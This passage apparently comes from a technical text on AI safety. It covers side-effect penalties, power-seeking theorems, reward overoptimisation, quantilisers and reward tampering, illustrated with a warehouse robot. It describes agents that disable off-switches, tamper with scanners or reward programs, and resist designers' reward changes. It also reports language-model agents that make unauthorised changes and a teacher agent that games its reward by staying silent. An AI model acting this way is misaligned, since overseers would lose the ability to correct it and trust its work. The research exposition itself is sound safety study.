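d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| possible states s. This measure grows with the damage, but each further broken crate adds less. If a state records only whether each of five crates is whole or broken, there are 2⁵ = 32 states. Breaking one crate puts 16 of them out of reach, for a deviation of 0.5. Breaking all five puts 31 out of reach, for a deviation of 0.97. The fifth crate adds only 1/32, so a robot that has already broken four has little reason to spare the last one. A list with one ability per crate avoids this, but someone has to choose which abilities to list.

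*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with a set of auxiliary rewards, which stand for other things the agent might be asked to do. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the adjusted reward as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could still earn on auxiliary reward i after action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose the agent could earn 10 and 6 on two auxiliary rewards after doing nothing, and 4 and 7 after some action. The changes add up to 6 + 1 = 7, so the penalty is 7/16 of λ.

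The auxiliary rewards need not include the intended one. Turner and colleagues argue that the ability to achieve one goal tends to come with the ability to achieve others, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the intended one. For example, spilling paint on a factory floor interferes with every task that requires a clean floor.

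The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that expects somebody to switch it off can gain a great deal of ability by preventing that. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to that gain.

### Tests in small grids

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in simple grid worlds with a hidden score for the designers' true preferences. With the starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility made the agent take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. With the inaction baseline, most versions put the rescued vase back. The measure based only on returning to the baseline did not stop the agent from pushing a box into a corner with any baseline. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three tests.

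The researchers chose β separately for each penalty and grid by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden score. The results show that a good setting exists in these grids, but not how to find one elsewhere, because designers of a real robot have no such score.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards. Most of their agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect world model. In each grid, the agent could cause one particular side effect:

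| Agent | Wedges crate in corner | Bumps into person | Disables off-switch | Undoes its rescue | Blocks a pallet meant for someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, starting state | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | No | No | No | Yes | No |
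| Attainable utility, losses only | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Attainable utility, full version | No | No | No | No | No |

Only the full version avoided all five. In one grid, as few as five random rewards were enough. A version that learned without a world model still disabled the off-switch. It compared disabling the switch immediately with doing nothing for only one step. Because it could still disable the switch after that step, disabling it immediately appeared to change very little. In the paper's worked example, with a discount factor of 0.996, the measured change is 1 when it should be 250.

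### SafeLife

These grids have at most dozens of states. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test the same idea in a world too large and changeable to list its states. It is a game on a 26 × 26 grid where cells come alive or die depending on how many live neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red patterns. The reward ignores the fragile green patterns that lie in between. The researchers measure side effects by comparing where the green cells end up with where they would have been without the agent.

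They trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, then tested them on 100 levels of each type. When removing patterns from an otherwise still board, agents with no penalty scored 0.76 for performance and 0.27 for damage to the green cells. A penalty of 1 lowered these to 0.70 and 0.19, and a penalty of 1.5 lowered them to 0.49 and 0.12. With larger penalties, agents tended to do nothing.

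On boards where some cells generated new life at random, the penalty again led the agent to interfere, destroying new growth to keep the board as it had been. A penalty of 0.5 raised the disruption of these random patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. In a test where the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64 to 6.7 per cent without reducing damage.

Attainable utility preservation did better. Turner and colleagues let an agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a small network to compress what it saw into a single number. That number was unrelated to the task and served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximise it and 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty.

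On the hardest building task, with random growth, the penalised agent earned 111 per cent of the unpenalised agent's reward with 39 per cent of the side effects. It did less well elsewhere, avoiding only a quarter of the side effects on a removal task. On a crowded building task, it earned less reward than the unpenalised agent and still caused 63 per cent of the side effects. The researchers tested these agents on the levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels. A high enough penalty made the agent stop moving.

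### Gaining power as a side effect

Charging for gains in ability makes sense only if planners tend to seek them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a theorem about when they do. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best possible return from s, and E averages over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is.

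Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. A switched-off robot must stay in one state, so its power is 0.5, the average reward of a single state. A robot that can go to any of nine stations in one step and stay there can pick the best, so its power is 0.9, the average of the highest of nine random rewards.

The theorem compares two actions, a and a′. If the futures available after a include a copy of those available after a′, with some states swapped, and the agent has no other way to reach those futures, then a is optimal for at least as many reward functions as a′. The count covers every way of shuffling a given reward function's values among the states, and the result holds whichever function is chosen. If ten different values are assigned to the nine stations and the off state, the off state gets the highest in one arrangement out of ten. A planner that maximises its long-run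 average reward would therefore avoid being switched off in 90 per cent of the arrangements.

The proof assumes a finite world that the agent observes fully, an optimal policy, and the right symmetry between the two sets of futures. The researchers expect the main conclusions to hold beyond these conditions. They also conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

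The most important objection is that nobody trains an agent by shuffling rewards. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent acts on the values it has, so its behaviour with shuffled values is little guide to what it will do. He also shows that the count depends on how one describes the world. If we replace the single off state with a network of 90 harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, and there are nine stations, the highest reward falls inside the network in 91 per cent of arrangements. The same reasoning then predicts that most agents will willingly switch themselves off, and anyone who finds that absurd should find the original inference absurd too.

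Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and noted that designers try to write good rewards, so they don't pick them at random. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), later theorems cover more kinds of decision-making and goals compatible with an agent's training, but Turner has since warned that trained policies do not necessarily optimise reward. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the idea that power is useful for most goals often fails to predict what an agent will do, but is more predictive when the agent could gain nearly absolute power.

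Thorstad is right that the theorem gives no probability that a real system will seek power. But designers can often check a particular reward without the theorem. For example, we could see without shuffling rewards that the robot had a reason to resist the supervisor's switch during plan C. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces an agent that acts on such a reason. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes one that gives a model the same decision twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the candidate to replace it. A model that judges the evidence consistently should make the same choice both times.

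### What these penalties miss

**The choice of abilities.** Plan C escapes the penalty because the list includes stock but omits working scanners. Random auxiliary rewards avoid the need for a list, but in SafeLife a random function of the screen usually did worse than the trained network. The entries in a list also count equally unless somebody weights them, and choosing the weights requires the knowledge that the penalty was meant to replace.

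In the 2019 grids, reaching the goal ended the episode, and the agent was penalised for losing the ability to do anything else. With a penalty of strength λ, it earned 1 − λ for finishing, and never finished when λ was above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the penalty's strength automatically, raising it after each harmful outcome and lowering it after safe ones. It also replaces the auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers, such as smaller AI models. The method can keep the rate of harm near a chosen target, provided somebody detects the harm.

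**Small steps.** Suppose each trip wears away a thousandth of the warehouse floor, and the robot's estimates of its own abilities are accurate to one part in a hundred. Under the stepwise baseline, the damage from each trip is too small to detect, and the next comparison starts from the worn floor. Comparing the robot's whole shift with a shift of inaction would reveal more of the wear, but would bring back offsetting.

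**Other people.** *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that these methods protect the agent's own options. If the robot can't drive a forklift, crushing one takes an ability away from the workers but not from the robot. The robot can also cause damage indirectly. If it parks across the wide aisle, a forklift driver may take the narrow one and break the crates there. The penalty will include those crates only if the robot's world model predicts what the driver will do.

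A penalty on side effects can stop the robot from doing work that needs large effects. Suppose the designers ask it to clear out ten items of spoiled stock, a job worth 30 points. At 5 points per lost ability, the penalty is 50, so the robot doesn't do the job. The designers can reduce the penalty to below 3 points per lost ability, which also makes plan B attractive again, or exempt the spoiled items by name. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains as well makes the problem worse, because it discourages improvements. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that uses the stepwise baseline but is penalised only for negative changes. This avoids discouraging improvements but gives up the protection against resisting shutdown.

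### Side effects of language model agents

Side effects are now a practical problem for agents that edit files and send emails. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term *harmful success* for when a coding agent completes a harmless request but also causes damage, such as by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. The user may never look for the damage because the task appears finished.

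It is hard to list an office agent's possible states or calculate its abilities. The benchmark described in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead lists the changes the user has authorised for each of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Any other change, apart from minor bookkeeping, counts as a side effect. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, cancelling the whole series is a violation.

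The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs overall and in 38.8 per cent of runs with ambiguous requests, where an agent should have asked a question before changing anything. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs still included an unauthorised change. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each completed about 88 per cent of tasks, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5 per cent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 per cent, so capability alone doesn't explain the difference.

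The benchmark doesn't measure how bad a change is, so an unnecessary comment on a ticket counts as much as an email to the wrong customer. It also needs a list of permitted changes for every task, which is feasible for cancelling a meeting but much harder for a week of open-ended work.

Developers can also label tools as read-only or destructive and add guards that block actions which are hard to reverse, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes. The labels are only advisory, so a guard that relies on them works only if they are accurate. Another option is to make the agent ask for confirmation before it acts. In a smaller test on 115 of the office tasks, this policy reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent for three models, but their task completion rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

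## Limiting how hard the planner optimises

Designers can limit how hard the planner pursues its reward instead of changing the reward with a penalty on side effects. Marklund and colleagues proved Goldilocks' Law, which guarantees that a useful limit exists but doesn't locate it, so other researchers have tried to measure the level of optimisation at which harm begins.

### Rise and fall

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave agents flawed rewards in four environments and varied the agents' network size, precision of control, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less intended reward. In some cases, agents past a certain level of capability abruptly switched to a different kind of behaviour, and their intended reward dropped sharply. Tests on agents just below that level would not have predicted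 the drop.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole curve for language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

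To measure how far a language model had moved from its starting policy π₀, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x))

Here π(x) is the probability that the new policy gives answer x. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that the old one rarely gave. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold score closely followed

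- d(a − b log d) when they trained the model by reinforcement learning
- d(a − bd) when they drew n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The second curve is a parabola, so a model that goes twice as far as the best distance loses everything it gained. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

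Larger reward models and more data led to higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Surprisingly, a language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger model did not over-optimise faster. Pan and colleagues' results suggest this won't hold for every kind of capability.

Engineers can also train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4 judging the answers.

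More recent work relates the limit to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the most a policy can gain over its starting point is roughly

σ √(2 min(K, log(pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes log(pM), the comparisons contain too little information to support further improvement, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

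In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs. The best achievable gain rose almost exactly in line with √(log M), although log M fitted nearly as well. On either fit, extra data adds little. For example, √(log M) is only 40 per cent larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600. These tests selected or reweighted sampled answers, so they don't show directly what happens when engineers train a policy.

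### Knowing when to stop

If the intended return rises before it falls, designers could stop training near the peak. They can't see the peak because they can't measure the intended return, but in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule that doesn't require that measurement. They first looked for this rise and fall in small artificial environments with random rewards, and found it in 19.3 per cent of their experiments as they optimised the proxy harder.

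Their geometric explanation represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The return is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so every reward function has a direction in which its return rises fastest. The points for all possible policies fill a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, like a cut gemstone.

Training on the proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction. As long as this is less than 90 degrees from the intended reward's direction, both the proxy return and the intended return rise. When the point reaches a face, it has to slide along it in a new direction that still raises the proxy return. If the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the intended reward's, the intended return starts to fall.

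Suppose the designers are confident that the two rewards are at most 40 degrees apart. While the point moves at 30 degrees to the proxy's direction, it is at most 70 degrees from the intended reward's direction, so the intended return must be rising. If the point then turns onto an edge at 60 degrees to the proxy's direction, it could be 100 degrees from the intended reward's direction, so the rule stops training. In general, training continues only while the maximum angle between the rewards and the angle between the point's movement and the proxy's direction add up to less than 90 degrees.

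The rule prevented the fall in tests but lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, because it guards against the worst intended reward within the assumed angle. It also depends on that angle, and designers who hadn't thought of the crates would probably guess one that was too small and stop optimising too late.

### Choosing from the best tenth

Designers can instead limit the planner by tying its choices to a base policy they trust. Suppose the warehouse robot's base policy, learned from human drivers, picks plan A on 98 per cent of shifts, plan B on 1.9 per cent and plan C on 0.1 per cent. Under this policy, the robot breaks an average of 0.019 × 5 = 0.095 crates per shift.

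Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a planner called a *quantiliser*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It ranks the plans by proxy return, keeps only the best fraction q of the base policy's probability, and picks a plan at random from that fraction. If q is a tenth, the robot keeps all of plan C's 0.1 per cent, all of plan B's 1.9 per cent and 8 percentage points of plan A's 98 per cent. Multiplying these by ten gives probabilities of 1 per cent for C, 19 per cent for B and 80 per cent for A. The robot now breaks an average of 0.95 crates per shift, exactly ten times as many as before.

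It can never do worse than this tenfold increase. Let D(a) be the base policy's probability of plan a, and Q(a) the quantiliser's. The quantiliser keeps at most D(a) of each plan and then divides by q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. For any harm c(a) that is never negative,

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The robot reaches the bound because every crate-breaking plan is in the best tenth. The designers don't need to know what the harm is, which is the method's main attraction. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on harm guarantees a higher proxy return.

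Ten times a small harm can still be too much. The base policy has an average intended value of 8.45, and the quantiliser's is −5.5. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee as

intended value ≥ proxy return − k/q

where k is the average loss that the proxy leaves out under the base policy. For the robot, k is 1.97, so the guarantee is 14.2 − 19.7 = −5.5.

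Quantilising hurts here because the base policy already picks the best plan nearly every time. Quantilising would help the planner that drew its plans at random, whose average intended value was also −5.5. Picking from the best half of that planner's candidates raises the average to 8.4, while picking from the best tenth gives 2.0 and from the best hundredth gives −69.5.

Carey tested quantilisers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, using human demonstrations as the base policy. The quantilisers beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the intended score in all three. But only one quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation, and only on one task. On the other two tasks, quantilising did somewhat worse.

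The bound also applies only to a single choice. If the robot quantilised each of its 20 steps separately with q at a tenth, each step would contribute a factor of ten, and the combined bound of 10²⁰ would be worthless. The robot should therefore quantilise whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a reasonably efficient algorithm.

### Charging for distance

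Developers of language models usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The planner maximises

Σ π(x)R(x) − β KL(π‖π₀)

where R(x) is the proxy return of plan x and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one plan to another can't improve the total, so R(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) must be the same for every plan. Rearranging gives

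π(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(R(x)/β)

Each plan's share is therefore its base probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its return. These are the results for the robot:

| Policy | A | B | C | Crates broken | Proxy return | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.095 | 10.4 | 8.45 |
| Quantiliser, best tenth | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.95 | 14.2 | −5.5 |
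| KL penalty, β = 10 | 83% | 12% | 5% | 0.60 | 14.2 | −1.0 |
| KL penalty, β = 5 | 20% | 21% | 60% | 1.04 | 38.0 | −24.5 |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 50 | −20 |

At β = 10, the robot earns the same proxy return as the quantiliser and breaks fewer crates, but it uses plan C nearly five times as often. Halving β raises plan C's share from 5 to 60 per cent. A designer who tested the robot at β = 10 and thought β = 5 a modest adjustment would greatly underestimate the change in its behaviour.

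Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did no better than stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

### Where the robot goes

A penalty on action probabilities can miss small changes that add up. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 steering corrections in a shift, and the base policy steers 1 centimetre left or right with equal probability. By the end of the shift, the robot is typically about 32 centimetres from the middle of the aisle. If a new policy steers right 60 per cent of the time, its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.02 nats per correction. But the robot ends up about 2 metres to the right, among the crates, where the base policy almost never goes.

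*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw and colleagues, compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. If μ and μ₀ are these frequencies for the new and base policies, the *chi-squared divergence* is

χ² = Σ μ²/μ₀ − 1

The χ² divergence penalises visits to rare states much more heavily than the KL divergence does. If a robot spends all its time in states where the base policy spends a thousandth of its time, the χ² divergence is 999, but the KL divergence is only 6.9.

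The paper proves that

intended gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

where r is the correlation between the two rewards on the steps the base policy takes, and must be positive. Both gains are average gains per step, measured in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. If the right-hand side is above zero, the new policy must be better than the base policy.

For the robot, r is about 0.93, because nearly every scan is a real delivery and broken crates are rare. If the three plans share no states, switching entirely to plan C gives a proxy gain of 0.55 and a penalty of 11.3. No mixture of the plans has a proxy gain larger than its penalty, so the robot keeps its base policy and its intended value of 8.45.

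In the experiments, some state-visit penalties did improve on the base policy. The table gives the intended return, where higher is better and each row has its own scale:

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
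| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In the glucose task, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's action probabilities, but it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

The researchers chose the best strength for each penalty using the intended return, which real designers don't have. Designers also can't calculate visit frequencies directly, so they have to train another network to tell the two policies' states apart. Penalising visits is the same as penalising actions for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for agents that use tools over many steps, so the method is more relevant now than when the paper first appeared. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

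### Rare but enormous errors

Imperfect rewards don't always lead to a fall. Suppose the proxy score equals an answer's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of real quality. If the variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The result is disappointing, but quality never falls. Since the gold score did fall in their experiments, the errors must have been of some other kind.

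Errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors occur far more often than a normal distribution would allow. Suppose a software fault can give the robot a return of 10,000 for delivering nothing, and the base policy triggers it on one shift in a million. A policy that triggers it on every shift has a KL divergence from the base policy of log(1,000,000) = 13.8. At β = 10 the penalty is only 138 points, so the robot will trigger the fault almost every time.

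The designers could raise β above 720, but the robot would then follow its base policy almost exactly and gain next to nothing from planning. It could also still exploit a rarer fault with a larger return. The quantiliser is more reliable because a robot that picks from the best tenth triggers the fault on at most one shift in 100,000, however large the false return.

### When the base policy is an imitation

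All these methods need a base policy that designers can trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and asks where such a heap would come from. For language models, the base policy usually comes from imitating people.

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this may not be enough. Suppose the human drivers would never move the scanner. Their past shifts can't prove this, so a model trained on them gives plan C a probability of 0.1 per cent. At β = 5, the planner raises this to 60 per cent. The planner's divergence from the imitation model is then only about 4 nats, but its divergence from the drivers is infinite.

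Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of people's behaviour and favours short ones. One such program is "act like these people until something new happens, then maximise the reward". The data can't rule this program out, so the imitator has to give it some probability, and a planner can follow it while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator small. More data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

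Nobody can build that imitator, so the researchers also ran an experiment with a real language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited its total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time.

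The agent used most of its divergence budget to start the silence, and continuing it used little more. Longer conversations therefore did not reduce the problem, and sometimes made it worse, even though the divergence per word was lower. The researchers recommend that developers monitor the total divergence instead of the average per word.

They also propose a pessimistic imitator, which considers several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns. If one model of the drivers gives plan C a probability of zero, the imitator does too, and the robot cannot choose that plan under any finite KL budget. When the lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking for help. If the true model is among those considered, then with high probability a robot that stays close to this imitator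 stays at least as close to the real people. The method is still theoretical because nobody knows how to approximate it efficiently enough for practical use.

### What is lost

A limit that blocks unusual harmful plans also blocks unusual useful ones. If the base policy would produce a brilliant plan once in a million attempts, a quantiliser that picks from the best tenth uses it at most once in 100,000. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation for this reason, since the expected loss of performance is too great. It describes robust training objectives and limits on the planning horizon as more promising.

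The objection is strongest for tasks like curing a disease, where people want something no human would have thought of. *When to use quantilization* argues that the method suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough, and where the reward or the demonstrations cover everything important. Parcel delivery may well be such a task. The guarantee also assumes that effects the reward omits can't make a plan much better than its reward suggests. Carey proves that if the omitted effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

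### Plans the world model overrates

A planner can over-optimise even with a perfect reward, because it chooses between predicted results. Suppose the robot compares 100 familiar routes, each worth 10, and its world model's estimates have a standard error of 0.5. The route with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 11.3, because it is the one the model overestimates most.

If there are also 100 routes through unfamiliar aisles, each worth 0 but estimated with a standard error of 5, the best of these appears to be worth about 12.5, so the robot will usually take it. With 10,000 routes of each kind, the best estimate is about 19.3 for the unfamiliar aisles and 11.9 for the others. The robot will then almost always choose an unfamiliar aisle, so searching more routes has made its choices worse.

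Engineers can reduce this problem by training several world models on the same experience, each from a different random starting point. Such a group is called an *ensemble*. Its members tend to agree where they have plenty of data and disagree where they don't. The planner can then score each plan as

average predicted return − κ × disagreement between the models

where κ sets how pessimistic it is. If the disagreement matches the standard errors above and κ is 2, the best of the 100 familiar routes scores about 10.3 and the best of the unfamiliar ones about 2.5, so the robot stays in the aisles it knows. MOPO, which Wang and colleagues include among the defences in their review of world-model safety, subtracts a similar penalty from the predicted reward at every step.

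The penalty should apply to uncertainty about how the warehouse works, not to randomness in the warehouse itself. If parcels reach the shelves at unpredictable times, the models in a good ensemble will agree on the probabilities, and the robot has no reason to avoid those shelves. A base policy can also help, because a planner that sticks to plans resembling its past experience stays where its world model is most accurate. Carey notes that researchers working on planning with learned models independently rediscovered quantilisation.

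A robot so pessimistic that it avoids every unfamiliar aisle will never find out that one of them is shorter. Designers can let the robot explore under supervision and make it pessimistic only when it works alone.

The models in an ensemble can also all make the same mistake. If they all learned from the same forward-facing camera, they may all predict that reversing through the short cut breaks nothing. An ensemble offers no protection against plan C, because every model would correctly predict that moving the scanner earns 50 points.

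## Keeping the planner from altering or manipulating its reward

Limiting optimisation makes plan C less likely, but the plan still earns 50 points. Some researchers try to remove that gain, so that even a planner that searches without limit would gain nothing by interfering with its reward.

### Two kinds of tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of reward tampering. An agent tampers with its *reward function* if it improperly changes the program that calculates the reward, or the human feedback that trains this program. It tampers with the *inputs* if it instead distorts the information the program receives.

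Plan C is input tampering because the robot moves the scanner so that a reading no longer means a delivery. If the scanner had always been within easy reach, rescanning a parcel would be ordinary reward hacking, because the robot would be exploiting a weak link the designers had left between readings and deliveries without changing it.

Suppose the reward program runs on a computer in the warehouse office, which gives the robot a fourth plan, D, that tampers with the reward function. The robot spends 14 steps reaching the computer and raising the reward for a scan from 10 to 100, then makes one safe delivery in the last 6 steps. It receives 100 − 20 = 80 points, more than under any other plan. The designers get one parcel for 20 steps of work, which is worth 10 − 20 = −10 points to them.

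Real software sometimes lets an agent alter its own reward. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set its own score.

### When tampering pays

The paper analyses both kinds with *causal influence diagrams*. A square stands for a decision the agent makes, a diamond for a reward and a circle for anything else that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. The robot has three such paths:

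- action → parcels on the table → scanner reading → reward
- action → position of the scanner → scanner reading → reward
- action → reward program → reward

The designers want the robot to use only the path through the parcels. An arrow in the diagram shows only that one thing can affect another, so the diagram doesn't prove that the robot will use the other paths. But if the designers can break a path, they remove the reason to tamper along it, however capable the planner becomes.

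Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks at first. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on two squares that change how much rocks and diamonds are worth. An ordinary planner gets the most reward by making both rocks and diamonds valuable and collecting all of them.

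### Would an advanced agent intervene?

A diagram can show that an agent could gain from tampering, but not that it would discover this. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover it. Designers send a reward to tell the agent that something about the world is good, and the agent has to work out what. The warehouse robot could conclude that parcels on the table produce reward, or that scanner readings do. Both explanations fit everything it sees when it works without tampering. Because the signal arrives with every reward, no observation can refute the idea that the signal was what mattered.

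One of the argument's six assumptions is that the agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person, so it will think of both explanations. Some critics reply that a trained agent may not be trying to obtain reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before the reward, so an agent might come to care about parcels rather than reward, much as a person can know that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it. This objection is serious for an agent that has stopped learning, but weaker for one that has to keep mastering new tasks. For example, an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to find out what earns points in each one, so it is already searching for the source of its reward.

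The agent must also have no strong built-in bias towards the intended explanation. This condition could fail in a small world, such as that of an agent that has only ever seen chess boards. For that agent, "winning earns reward" is much simpler than a description of the computer that records the win. But the warehouse robot's world model already includes the scanner, so neither explanation is much simpler than the other.

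Two further assumptions are that the agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally, and that it can test the explanations cheaply. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that readings are what count. It can find out by trying plan C for one shift. If it is right, it earns 50 in that shift and every later one. If it is wrong, it earns −20 once and then goes back to plan A, which earns 10 a shift. Over N shifts, testing earns on average

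0.1 × 50N + 0.9 × (−20 + 10(N − 1)) = 14N − 27

and never testing earns 10N. The test is therefore worthwhile if the robot counts the rewards of at least seven shifts. A robot that cares about only one shift would expect −13 from the test and 10 from plan A, so it would never find out.

The argument also assumes that an agent with a wide range of actions can probably find a way to control its reward, and that a sufficiently advanced agent can outmanoeuvre the people who try to stop it. Neither assumption holds for a warehouse robot. Intervening in the reward leads to catastrophe only if the agent also tries to keep its reward high for a long time, and so has a reason to prevent people from putting the scanner back.

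The argument doesn't establish how likely any of this is, but designers can use it to see where to intervene. Cohen and colleagues discuss several approaches, including short-sightedness, imitation, quantilising and risk aversion, and have concerns about all of them.

### Judging the future by today's reward

One way to stop plan D is to change how the planner scores the future. Let θ_t be the settings of the reward program at time t. An ordinary planner adds up the rewards it expects to receive, R(s_t; θ_t), so it gains by changing the settings. In *current-reward planning*, a planner at time k instead adds up

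Σ R(s_t; θ_k)

and so judges every future state by the settings in force now. It can't change θ_k, because those settings were already in place before it acted. Plan D then earns 10 for its single scan, for a total of −10, and the robot has no reason to visit the office. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code.

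This creates a new difficulty when the designers want to change the reward themselves. Suppose they lock the scanner in place and plan to start deducting 20 points for each broken crate from the next shift. Judged by today's settings, the next shift is worth 30 points if the robot keeps using plan B, but only 10 if the change makes it switch to plan A. A robot that foresees the switch would give up any amount below 20 points to prevent the change. In the grid world, such a planner avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

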